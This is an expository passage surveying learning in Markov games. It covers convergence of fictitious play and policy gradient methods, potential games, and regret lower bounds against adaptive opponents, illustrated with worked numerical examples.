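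The theorem for this version guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to ε. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.8, the theorem shows that a player can gain at most 10,125ε by deviating. At ε = 0.02 this bound is 202.5, which is uninformative because no player can gain more than 10. The bound falls below 0.1 only if players try a random action less than about once in 100,000 rounds. The simulation suggests that the rule does much better than the bound.

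A player who cannot see the opponent's actions can't form beliefs about how the opponent plays. For this case, Ozdaglar and colleagues describe decentralized Q-learning, in which each player estimates the value of each of its own actions in each state. After each round, the player adjusts the estimate for the action it took, using its payoff and the estimated value of the next state.

To make this work, the player also uses a smoothed best response, which gives every action some probability and better actions more, and divides each adjustment by the action's probability. The division makes all estimates move at the same average speed, including those for rarely chosen actions. A separate estimate of each state's value changes more slowly, for the same reason as before.

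The value estimates then converge to near the equilibrium values in zero-sum games. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to the temperature τ, which sets how random the smoothed response is. At γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1, with four actions per player, the bound is about 256τ. The error goes to zero if the players lower τ over time at a suitable rate.

In a case between these two, players see the opponent's actions but receive noisy payoffs and don't know the transition probabilities. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, proved that a smoothed rule converges in this setting, in both zero-sum and identical-interest Markov games. They also note that smoothing guarantees a player almost no regret in repeated games, unlike ordinary fictitious play.

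### A shared value estimate

The players' tables sum to zero if both use the same value estimate with opposite signs. David Leslie, Steven Perkins and Zibo Xu used this approach in a 2020 continuous-time model. Each player's mixed action moves towards its best response in the auxiliary game, while a single continuation value per state slowly follows the payoff from the current mixed actions. In the thief example, if both players choose each store half the time, the thief averages 1 and the guard averages −1, so their estimates sum to zero.

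A drawback of the Leslie model is that each player has to track its own past behaviour as well as the opponent's, and value a state by how both have played instead of by how well the player itself could do. Sayin and colleagues regard this as less natural for a self-interested player. In the main version of the model, players also adjust their mixed actions in every state at every moment, which no one playing the game could do. Leslie and colleagues studied another version that follows actual play, but it too runs in continuous time.

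Baudin and Laraki adapted the idea to discrete rounds and allowed the values of states to change as fast as the players' beliefs. Their players best-respond to the observed frequencies of their opponent's actions. After each round, they update their beliefs only for the current state but recalculate the value of every state, which they can do because they know the payoffs and transition probabilities.

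In identical-interest Markov games, fictitious play converges exactly to the set of stationary equilibria. When one player switches to a better response, the common payoff rises. The payoff can fall only when players change at the same time without accounting for each other, and the resulting loss in round n is of order 1/n². These losses have a finite sum, so they cannot cancel the gains forever.

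Zero-sum games have no common payoff that keeps rising, and updating at equal speeds leaves an error. If the relative speed of the value updates settles near some level, play converges only to an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to that level. Baudin and Laraki remove the error by slowing the value updates in steps, halving their relative speed after a number of rounds that the players can compute in advance.

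The case where players with identical interests keep separate estimates was harder. Two players with the same payoffs but different beliefs will estimate different values for the next state, so their tables will no longer match. Baudin and Laraki listed convergence in this case as an open problem in 2022.

### When one player controls the transitions

*Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) showed that fictitious play converges in identical-interest Markov games with any number of players, if a single player's actions determine the next state.

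Control by one player helps because the other player's continuation value then has no effect on that player's choices in the auxiliary game. If only player 1 affects the next state, player 2's continuation value depends only on player 1's action. For any given action of player 1, it adds the same amount to all of player 2's payoffs, so it doesn't change which action player 2 prefers. We can therefore replace it with player 1's continuation value, which keeps an identical-interest game identical-interest, or with the negative of that value, which keeps a zero-sum game zero-sum.

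Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, used this to cover games in which a different player may control the transitions in each state. The stage payoffs may be opposed in some states and identical in others, and the players may have different discount factors. Even when the stage payoffs always sum to zero, different discount factors mean that the game as a whole is not zero-sum. For example, if the thief discounts at 0.8 and the guard at 0.9, their continuation values do not sum to zero.

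The learning rule also differs in that the players divide time into epochs of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, and treat each epoch as a complete game. They keep separate estimates for each number of rounds left. Nothing follows the last round, so its table never changes and smoothed fictitious play settles there. The table for the round before it then settles as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn.

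This is slow, because after 1,000 epochs the players have played 500,500 rounds but have played the final round only 1,000 times. They also have to coordinate to start and end their epochs together, and the number of estimates they store keeps growing.

The paper corrects an earlier version, whose abstract claimed convergence whenever smoothed fictitious play converges in repeated play with the stage payoffs. The correction limits this claim to stage payoffs that induce a zero-sum or identical-interest game. Sayin doesn't explain the change, but a simple construction shows why this argument can't support the broader claim. Shapley showed that fictitious play cycles in a game where player 1 has three actions. Subtracting 10 from player 1's payoff for two of those actions makes the third always best, so learning converges. But if those two actions also lead to states worth 10 more to player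 1 after discounting, the auxiliary game is Shapley's original game again, and learning cycles.

### How fast the players get there

None of the convergence theorems for fictitious play in this section gives a rate. In 2022 Baudin and Laraki described finding one as an open problem even for repeated games. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in 2026 that convergence can be slow in the worst case. Their result applies directly to Markov games, because a repeated zero-sum game is a Markov game with one state. In that case, the rule of Sayin and colleagues is ordinary fictitious play if the Q-values start at the stage payoffs and the belief is a plain average of past actions. No single inverse power of the number of rounds can therefore bound its error in all zero-sum Markov games.

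Other learning rules do have convergence rates. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe two from 2021, one by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues and one by Shicong Cen and colleagues, with guarantees for the last iterate, meaning the players' current policies rather than an average over past ones. Both rules need exact or very accurate continuation values. To estimate these values from play, players using the rule by Wei and colleagues have to coordinate, interacting for many rounds before each change of policy.

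In 2023, Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng gave an algorithm that needs no coordination between the players. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. In a repeated zero-sum game, the distance of the current policies from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. In Markov games where play keeps returning to every state, the distance shrinks slightly more slowly than t^(−1/9), and halving it takes a little over 512 times as many rounds. Without the assumption that play keeps returning to every state, they proved only a weaker guarantee, which counts errors only in the states that play reaches.

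Part of the slowness is unavoidable. Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that when players see only their own payoffs and don't communicate, no learning rule can guarantee that their current policies approach equilibrium faster than about t^(−1/4), even in a repeated game. Their average policies can approach it at about t^(−1/2).

### General-sum games

Fictitious play does not converge in every general-sum Markov game, because Shapley's counterexample is a Markov game with a single state. In general-sum games, the two-timescale rule still guarantees that if the beliefs converge, they converge to an equilibrium. It also guarantees that a player whose opponent settles on a stationary policy eventually plays a best response to it.

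The known proofs require the players' interests to be either opposed or identical, though this requirement loosens somewhat when one player at a time controls the transitions. The pasture game meets none of these conditions, because the farmers' interests are mixed and the pasture stays Rich only if both cooperate. The thief and guard game with different discount factors doesn't meet them either, because capture depends on both players' actions.

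Discounting also matters. Sayin and colleagues cite a 2007 example by Gijs Schoenmakers, János Flesch and Frank Thuijsman with two players, two states and two actions per state, in which players care about long-run average payoffs. A version of fictitious play can fail to reach a stationary equilibrium in this game, although fictitious play always converges in repeated games with two actions per player if players break ties suitably.

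The keep/send game shows that a convergence theorem may not guarantee a stationary equilibrium. Only one player moves in each state, so the backward argument for Sayin's epochs works without any condition on the payoffs, and the players' choices converge for each number of rounds left. But working backwards from the end of an epoch is the same calculation as value iteration from zero. If the smoothing is slight, the learned choices therefore follow the same five-step loop, and the players' policies never become stationary however long the epochs grow.

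## Gradient learning when payoffs are not concave

A player using policy gradient changes its action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that raises its own expected payoff fastest, whereas a player using fictitious play jumps to whichever action looks best. Policy gradient needs no beliefs about the other players, and much of modern reinforcement learning builds on it. A player's payoff in a repeated game is linear in its own action probabilities, but in a Markov game it can be non-concave, and the usual convergence proofs then fail.

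### How the payoff curves

In the earlier example, the player earns 1 per round until it leaves, so staying with probability x each round is worth x/(1 − γx). The table compares this value, for γ = 0.9, with the straight line that a repeated game would give.

| Probability of staying | Payoff | Straight line | Slope of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 9 | 27.7 |
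| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A payoff is concave if a mixture of two policies always earns at least the weighted average of their payoffs. Here, the halfway mixture earns far less than that.

The slope of a player's payoff with respect to the probability of an action is the expected discounted number of visits to the state, times the action's Q-value averaged over the other players' actions. In this example both factors equal 1/(1 − γx). A player who stays more often faces the choice more often, and each choice to stay is worth more, so the slope grows from 1 to 100.

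Baudin and Laraki point out that with more states, payoffs need not even be quasi-concave, so a mixture of two policies can earn less than either one. For example, suppose a player can take 1 and end the game, or move to a second state where one action pays 4, the other pays 0, and both end the game. With γ = 3/4, the 4 is worth 3 from the first state. A player who moves on with probability x and then chooses the action that pays 4 with probability y earns 1 − x + 3xy. The policies x = 0, y = 0 and x = 1, y = 1/3 both earn 1, but the policy halfway between them earns 0.75.

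### What concavity is for

If a payoff is concave, a player falls short of its best policy by at most the gain that the slope predicts for moving there. Proofs that gradient learners have small regret bound the regret by the sum of these predicted gains over time. In the staying example at x = 1/2, the slope predicts a gain of about 1.65 (3.3 × 1/2) from moving to x = 1, but the true gain is 9.09. So a learner could make the predicted gains small on average and still have large regret.

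Concavity also justifies averaging a player's policies over time. Suppose two players learn matching pennies by gradient steps, and let a and b be how far their probabilities of heads are above 1/2. The player who wants to match earns 4ab and the other earns −4ab. With a step size of 0.05, the first adds 0.2b to a in each round and the second subtracts 0.2a from b. Their distance from equilibrium grows by about 2% per round, so they spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. In a repeated zero-sum game, the average of their policies still approaches equilibrium, but in a Markov game, a player's average policy may not earn the average of its policies' payoffs. For example, a player who stays throughout one play of the game and leaves at once in the next averages 5, but its average policy earns 0.91.

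### Why a single learner still succeeds

Despite the curvature, policy gradient works for a player who learns alone. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a property called gradient domination, which takes over the role of concavity. In one version,

shortfall ≤ (largest visit ratio) × (largest gain that the slopes predict).

The visit ratio for a state is how often the best policy visits it divided by how often the current policy does. At x = 1/2, a player who always stays makes 10 discounted visits and the current policy makes 1.82, so the ratio is 5.5. Multiplying this ratio by the predicted gain of 1.65 gives 9.09, which is exactly the shortfall.

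If no small change in the policy raises the payoff, the predicted gain is zero. The shortfall is then also zero, as long as the visit ratio is finite, which holds if the current policy reaches every state. If the ratio is infinite, a learner can get stuck. In the prize example, a player at x = 0, y = 0 earns 1 and could earn 3 at x = y = 1, but no small change raises its payoff. Moving on more often lowers the payoff because the player would not pick the prize, and changing y has no effect because the player never reaches the second state. If the game sometimes started in the second state, the player would learn to pick the prize there, and once y passed 1/3 it would also start moving on from the first state.

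Reaching every state with a tiny probability is enough in theory, but learning can then be extremely slow. If the only reward comes after 20 correct choices in a row and the player makes each with probability 1/2, it reaches the reward about once in a million attempts, and the slopes of its payoff are about as small.

The result is less surprising when the payoff is written in terms of the policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the player takes each action in each state. The payoff is linear in these numbers because each visit adds its stage payoff. In the staying example, the payoff is the expected discounted number of times the player stays, which ranges from 0 to 10. The midpoint, 5, corresponds to staying with probability 10/11 rather than 1/2. For a single learner, the lack of concavity therefore comes only from writing the payoff as a function of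 the policy.

### Equilibria that learners need not reach

If the other players' policies are fixed, a player in a Markov game faces a single-player problem of this kind, so gradient domination holds for each player separately. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses this to prove that, when play reaches every state, the profiles at which no player has an uphill direction are exactly the stationary equilibria, so gradient learners can stop only at these equilibria.

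However, gradient learners may never converge. A single learner climbs a fixed payoff function, but in a game, the function each player climbs changes whenever another player changes strategy. In matching pennies, the learners spiral away from the only equilibrium.

In general games, convergence is guaranteed only locally. Gradient learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium, where every deviation makes the deviating player worse off, reach it in finitely many steps. The guaranteed neighbourhood can be tiny. In the pasture with γ = 0.8, if we treat Poor as a state with no choices and start in each state with equal probability, the theorem covers only farmers who already cooperate with probability about 99.99%. But two farmers who start with the same policy and learn at the same speed reach mutual cooperation from any starting probability above the break-even point of about 0.56.

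### Zero-sum games with one slow learner

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. Each player sees the state and its own actions and payoffs. The game stops with some positive probability in every round, which has the same effect as discounting. After each play, a player raises the probabilities of the actions it took if its total payoff was high and lowers them if it was low. It also sometimes acts at random to explore.

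The players have to learn at very different speeds. For a target error of ε, the step sizes are of order ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the fast player's step size is about 30,000 times the slow player's. The fast player therefore stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect improves its worst-case payoff. Fictitious play also used two speeds, but for beliefs and values rather than for the two players.

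The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over its policies during learning. The players can swap roles and repeat the process to get a good policy for the other player. They have to agree in advance on who is slow, so they are not fully independent.

Learning at equal speeds is hard to analyse because many convergence proofs require that the players' combined gradient step never point away from the equilibrium, and this condition can fail. Daskalakis and colleagues found a counterexample with a single state and two actions per player. Its payoff is the expected stage payoff divided by the probability that the game stops in a round, a form that John von Neumann studied in 1945. In one version, the game stops only one round in ten when the minimising player uses its first action. If both players use their first actions, the minimiser collects 1 per round, or 10 in total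 on average. The equilibrium is for both to use their second actions, but the minimiser's gradient towards its first action is so large that the combined step points away from the equilibrium.

In their simulations, a method that takes a trial step before each real one still converged in such games when the players learned at equal speeds. They left a proof as an open problem.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses a different method to guarantee convergence for players who learn at equal speeds. Each player takes gradient steps in the auxiliary game of the current state, where its payoff is linear in its mixed action, so curvature does not affect these steps. The values that define the auxiliary games stay fixed until play has visited every state, and then change by a limited amount. Each player also adds a penalty that keeps its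 action probabilities away from zero, and reduces the penalty only as fast as its value estimates improve.

If play reaches every state within a bounded expected time under all policies, the current policies approach equilibrium at a rate of about t^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with over 512 times for the earlier rule of Cai and colleagues. Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound shows that no rule for players with this little information can do substantially better, even in a repeated game. So at least in this class of games, having several states no longer makes the exponent worse.

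The constants in the bound are still large. The bound grows like (1 − γ)^(−9/4), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of rounds it requires by a billion, even if play reaches the states just as quickly.

### Linear-quadratic games

When players' interests are not opposed, gradient learners can fail even near the only equilibrium. In a linear-quadratic game, the state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Each round, the next state is a linear function of the current state and every player's control, and each player has a cost that is quadratic in the state and its own control. Control engineers use the single-player version as a basic model, and policy gradient solves it.

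Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, considered players whose controls are linear functions of the state. They proved that gradient learning can come to rest only at Nash equilibria. But an equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts the learners along some directions and repels them along others. Players who start at a random point near such an equilibrium have zero probability of converging to it, however small their steps.

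The pasture's break-even point is unstable too, but farmers who leave it end up at another equilibrium. A linear-quadratic game may have only one equilibrium, so learners who avoid it have no other equilibrium to converge to.

Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with two state variables and two policy parameters per player. They drew 1,000 random rules for how the state changes at each setting of the costs and controls. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient learners avoid. In one simulated game, small deviations from equilibrium shrank in two directions and grew in the other two, by up to about 1% per step. The players ended up in a cycle, and their average policies did not match the equilibrium.

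Saddle points of this kind cannot occur in zero-sum linear-quadratic games. For general-sum games, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) describes later work that proves convergence under extra conditions. Hambly and colleagues proved that a variant called natural policy gradient converges in games of fixed length with enough random noise in the state. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies a continuous-time version in which each player's policy depends only on its own state. The learners converge quickly, but they reach an exact equilibrium only if the interactions between players are symmetric enough.

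### Markov potential games

Gradient learning works well when all the players are in effect maximizing the same function. A one-shot game is a potential game if some function of the action profile, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes its action. In the prisoner's dilemma in Rich, defecting always gains a farmer 1, so the number of defectors is a potential.

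Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea from actions to policies. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if, for each starting state s, there is a function Φ_s of the policy profile such that

Φ_s(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ_s(π_i, π_−i) = V_i,s(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i,s(π_i, π_−i)

for every player i. Here V_i,s is player i's expected discounted payoff from state s, the player switches from policy π_i to π_i′, and the others keep π_−i.

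Each player's payoff then has the same slope in that player's own policy as Φ does, so when all players take gradient steps at the same time, they take one gradient step on Φ. If the steps are small enough, each one raises Φ by an amount that depends on how far the policies move. Φ cannot rise forever, so at some point the policies barely move. No player's payoff then rises steeply in any direction its policy can move, and gradient domination makes the profile an approximate equilibrium.

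If the players know their exact gradients, then within a number of steps of order 1/ε² they reach a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. If they estimate gradients from play, the bound is of order 1/ε⁶. The theorem guarantees only that some profile along the way is this good, which need not be the last one. The bound for exact gradients also grows like (1 − γ)^(−5), so it is 100,000 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

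Learning worked much better in simulations than the bounds suggest. Eight players chose among four locations and preferred crowded ones, but if more than four gathered in one place, everyone's payoffs fell until the players spread out evenly. In every run the players learned to split equally between the two best locations, which avoids this drop in payoffs. These runs used step sizes several thousand times larger than the theorem allows, but learning did not converge reliably when the steps were ten times larger still.

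### Why a potential in every state is not enough

The pasture has a potential in each state, since payoffs in Poor are constant, but the game as a whole has none. To see this, suppose two farmers start by always defecting, then change their policies in Rich one at a time. For each change, the table shows the payoff to the farmer who makes it, starting from Rich with γ = 0.8.

| Change | Payoff before | Payoff after |
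|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 switches to always cooperating | 4.29 | 2.14 |
| Farmer 2 switches to cooperating half the time | 8.57 | 10.50 |
| Farmer 1 goes back to defecting | 6.00 | 6.43 |
| Farmer 2 goes back to defecting | 3.21 | 4.29 |

The four changes add up to a gain of 1.29, so a potential would have to rise by that amount. But both farmers are back where they started, so it would also have to be unchanged, and therefore no potential exists. The changes do not cancel out because how long the pasture stays Rich depends on both policies together, and this multiplies the whole stage payoff, including the part that depends only on the neighbour.

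An example by Leonardos and colleagues shows that a Markov game as a whole can be purely competitive even when each state has a potential. Player A gets 2 in every round in state 0, and player B gets 2 in every round in state 1. Each player picks one of two actions, which affect only the next state. The state stays the same if the actions match and switches if they differ. Each state has a potential because no action affects a stage payoff.

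In equilibrium both players choose at random, and with γ = 0.9 each player values its own good state at 11 and the other at 9. In state 0, A gets 11.9 if the actions match and 10.1 if they don't, while B gets 8.1 and 9.9. The auxiliary game is therefore matching pennies, although the stage game involves no conflict over actions. The game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so it is not a Markov potential game, since every Markov potential game has one.

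The reverse also happens. If two players play a zero-sum round and in the next round each receives what the other earned, adjusted for discounting, their total payoffs are equal, so the game over both rounds has a potential, although the first round alone does not.

If the game in each state has a potential, the whole Markov game has one too, provided the players' actions do not affect the next state. But this condition removes the feature that distinguishes Markov games from repeated games. Games in which all players always receive the same payoff are also Markov potential games, no matter how the players' actions affect the state.

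### Games that almost have a potential

Exact potentials are rare, so recent work allows approximate ones. In a Markov α-potential game, a player's gain from changing its policy may differ from the change in the potential by up to α. Etesami studied players who see the state and only their own realised costs, and measured the most any player could gain by deviating, averaged over time. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, this average shrinks like T^(−1/4), where T is the length of learning. If they update after every round during one continuous run, it shrinks like T^(−2/15). Halving the average therefore takes about 16 times as long in the first case and 180 times as long in the second.

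Both bounds also contain terms that do not shrink. One comes from α, another from bias in the players' estimates, and a third from how much one player's action can change the next state. Because of the third term, the result is most useful when there are many players who each have little influence, such as schedulers who send jobs to shared machines. It is of little use for the pasture, where a single defection changes the next state from certainly Rich to certainly Poor.

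Potentials also help when players care about more than a sum of stage payoffs. In a convex Markov game, a player's payoff can be any concave function of its occupancy measure. For example, a patrolling robot may want to spread its visits evenly over an area. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves that gradient domination still holds for each player in a broader class of games, so the resting points of gradient learning are again the equilibria. This also gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. A gradient step, followed by a correction that keeps the probabilities valid, maps policy profiles continuously to policy profiles. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some profile unchanged, and that profile is an equilibrium.

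If such a game has a potential, players using exact gradients again reach an ε-equilibrium in order 1/ε² steps. Learning from samples takes order 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε⁴ if the players can restart the game from any state. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 or 10,000 samples, compared with a million under the earlier 1/ε⁶ bound.

### Players who move only their own state

Another kind of structure removes the curvature rather than giving the players a common function to climb. Suppose each player has its own state, which depends only on its own actions, while payoffs depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, two firms' investments might each affect only the investing firm's factory. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) describes households with solar panels and batteries. Each household's stored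 energy depends on its own consumption and weather, but the price it pays for extra energy depends on total demand.

In general, the occupancy measures available to a player depend on the other players' policies, because the other players also affect the state. When each player has a separate state that the others don't affect, the available measures depend only on the player's own transition probabilities. If the other players' policies are fixed, the player's long-run average payoff is then linear in its own occupancy measure, as it is for a single learner. The Markov game becomes a one-shot game in which players choose occupancy measures, and the regret arguments for repeated games apply again.

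*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) turned this into a learning rule for players who see only their own states, actions and payoffs. Each player estimates its own transition probabilities while it learns. Its average regret against any fixed stationary policy shrinks like T^(−1/2), the usual rate for repeated games, so average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Unlike the 2023 rule, this one doesn't need a signal to tell all players when to update.

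The number of rounds also depends on how many states each player has, rather than on how many joint states there are. Ten players with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but each player only has to learn about its own ten.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard with separate states, because repeated games are a special case and the problem is already PPAD-hard there. Etesami's proof that the current policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium assumes a stability condition, roughly that the players' combined gradients always point towards one equilibrium. Even the game of chicken violates this condition, because it has three equilibria.

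## Playing against an opponent who changes policy

So far, most learners have faced others who learn by the same or a similar rule. A learner may also meet an opponent who follows no known rule, or who wants to hurt it. In a repeated game this does little harm, because some rules keep regret against any opponent to about the square root of the number of rounds. In a Markov game, such an opponent can make it impossible to achieve low regret in any realistic amount of play.

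Most results on this question concern games played in K episodes of H steps each. The game restarts after every episode, and each step gives an undiscounted payoff between 0 and 1. Let V(μ, ν) be the learner's expected payoff in an episode when it uses policy μ and the opponent uses ν, and let μ_k and ν_k be their policies in episode k. Regret again compares the learner with the best fixed policy. Here that policy, called the hindsight policy, is the μ with the highest total of V(μ, ν_k) over the K episodes.

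### What a deviation would have met

When a farmer in the repeated pasture game sees the neighbour cooperate, the payoff table shows what each of the farmer's actions would have earned that round. In a Markov game, the learner may not be able to work this out, because its action can change the state in which the opponent acts. For example, the learner might enter the left or the right room, after which the opponent acts in that room. If the learner goes left, it doesn't see what the opponent would have done in the right room, so it can't tell what going right would have earned. Ten such choices in a row produce 1,024 possible paths, and the learner sees only one per episode.

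Not seeing the opponent's moves does little harm if the opponent uses the same Markov policy in every episode. The learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and what it observes in a state in one episode is evidence about that state in later episodes. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the best algorithms keep regret to order √(H³SAK) (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*). If the opponent changes policy between episodes, the learner may combine observations from different policies and plan against a policy the opponent never used.

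A learner could treat each complete policy as a single action and try them all. With N policies and bandit feedback, regret over K episodes is about √(NK), which is fine when N is small. But a game with two states, two actions and 20 steps has 2⁴⁰ deterministic Markov policies, about a trillion.

No method entirely avoids regret that grows exponentially with episode length. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied a single learner in an environment whose transition probabilities change arbitrarily between episodes, as they can when an opponent changes policy. They proved that the best achievable regret is of order √((SA)^H K), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. With SA = 4 and ten steps, and ignoring constants, the average regret per episode falls below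 0.1 only after about 100 million episodes.

### One state and a coin flip

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives an example with a single state. Both players choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps. The learner's only reward comes at the last step, and is 1 if the two actions match. Before each episode, the opponent draws one of the 2^H deterministic Markov policies at random, which is a list of H random bits. The learner sees the whole list after the episode.

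The last bit is a fair coin flip that nothing earlier predicts, so every learner earns 1/2 per episode on average.

The hindsight policy may depend on history, so it can use the opponent's first H − 1 bits, which we can call the opening. For each opening, it plays the last bit that followed that opening most often in the K episodes. If an opening came up only once, this is certain to be right, and otherwise it is right at least half the time. Any two episodes share an opening with probability 1/2^(H−1), so the chance that a given episode shares its opening with some other is at most (K − 1)/2^(H−1). This is below 1/2 as long as K ≤ 2^(H−2). On average, then, at least half of the episodes have an opening of their own, and the hindsight policy earns at least

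½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

per episode. The learner's regret is therefore at least K/4. Further episodes cannot lower the expected regret, because the hindsight policy can always earn 1/2 in each of them, so for larger K it is at least 2^(H−2)/4. The two cases together give a bound of order min(K, 2^H). With 20 steps, the regret is at least a quarter of the number of episodes for the first 262,144 episodes.

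After that, regret grows more slowly. Each opening has come up about n = K/2^(H−1) times, and in n coin flips the more common side comes up about 0.4√n times more than n/2. Summing this excess over all openings gives a regret of about 0.4√(2^(H−1)K). This grows with √K, as in repeated games, but with an extra factor that is exponential in H. With 20 steps, the average regret falls below 0.01 only after about 830 million episodes.

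This learner has not missed an opportunity, since nobody could have predicted the coin flips. The hindsight policy looks good because it can memorise noise by making a separate choice for every opening. A Markov policy makes only one choice at the last step, and the learner's regret against the best Markov policy would be about 0.4√K. The example shows that history-dependent policies are too demanding a standard, but a learner might still be able to compete with the best Markov policy.

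### Opponents who hide a harder problem

Liu, Wang and Jin also rule this out for learners who see the opponent's moves but not its policies. In both their constructions, the opponent's play recreates a single-player problem already known to be hard.

In one construction, an opponent with a single history-dependent policy recreates a hidden-state problem that works like a combination lock. The hidden state starts out good and stays good only while the learner plays the secret action, one of four, at each step. The good and bad states look identical until the end, when the learner gets a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

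In the Markov game, both players see the state, so the opponent has to hide the information. The players take turns determining the next state. The learner's turn leads to a state that records its move, and the opponent's turn determines what the learner observes next. Because the opponent remembers the whole episode, it can choose each observation with the same probability as in the hidden problem. In this example, it shows the same observation until the end and gives a reward only if all the learner's moves were right. Seeing the opponent's moves doesn't help the learner, because each move is just the next state, which the learner sees anyway.

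The winning policy plays the secret sequence, and it is Markov because each move depends only on the step. With ten secret moves there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. A learner that tries a new one in each episode needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the right one, and gets no reward until then. In general, the regret is at least of order min(K, 2^H).

In the other construction, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random for each episode. The learner therefore faces a problem whose rules change from episode to episode, and isn't told which rules apply. Each policy carries out one set of rules by choosing the next state and the payoff on the opponent's turns. The opponent needs no memory within an episode, because the rules depend only on the current state and the learner's last action. But it keeps the same policy for the whole episode, which links the steps together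 much as memory would. Using a hard family of such problems from Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues, Liu, Wang and Jin show that regret against the best Markov policy is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H.

An earlier lock by Tian and colleagues makes the link between steps easier to see, although the learner can't see the opponent's moves and the opponent uses many more policies. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1. In every episode the opponent flips coins to decide which label is the right one at each step. A learner in the right state reaches the next right state only if it chooses the correct action, which depends on the label and on a secret bit that never changes. After one mistake, it can't reach another right state in that episode. Since the labels are random, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the choice was correct, so the learner finds out whether it stayed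 on the right path only at the end of the episode. The regret is at least of order min(√(2^H K), K).

By Blackwell's theorem, memory does not help against a stationary opponent, but it can help when the opponent changes policy. Wang and colleagues point out that the first state of an episode may reveal which rules are in force, and a learner that remembers that state can beat every Markov policy.

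### If the opponent's policies come to light

If the learner finds out the opponent's policy after each episode, it can calculate what each of its own policies would have earned against that policy, just as it can calculate what each action would have earned in a round of a repeated game. This requires the transition probabilities, but those never change, and the learner can estimate them from the states and both players' moves.

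Liu, Wang and Jin built on this with a rule that keeps a weight on every deterministic Markov policy and raises the weights of those that would have done well. The rule adds a bonus to the calculated payoff where the learner has little data. Even if the opponent's policies depend on history, its regret against the best Markov policy is of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A now counts pairs of actions. The bound depends on the number of the learner's policies only through its logarithm, which is about 28 for a trillion policies.

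They also proved a √K rate against history-dependent hindsight policies if the opponent uses few policies. The opponent in the coin-flip game uses 2^H policies, so the guarantee does not help there.

The remaining obstacle is computation, since no computer can update a weight for each policy once the game is moderately long. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, showed that probably no fast algorithm can have small regret against arbitrary opponents, because it would also solve a problem called learning parity with noise, which researchers believe to be hard. In that problem, each example is a random string of bits, labeled by whether the bits in a secret set of positions contain an odd number of 1s. The label is wrong in, say, 10% of examples, and the task is to find the secret set.

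A game with two states and two actions per player shows the connection. The state is Even or Odd, and play starts in Even. At each step before the last, the opponent plays a bit while the learner counts or skips it, and the state flips if the learner counts a 1. At the last step, the opponent plays the label, and the learner earns 1 if the state matches it. The learner earns 0.9 per episode on average by counting exactly the secret positions, and 0.5 by counting any other fixed set.

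The learner sees every bit and every label, and with 20 positions, a few hundred episodes give it enough information to identify the right set among about a million. The difficulty is finding that set, because each additional position doubles the number of candidates and no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of positions. Revealing the opponent's policies would not help, since its moves don't depend on the state and the learner has already seen them all.

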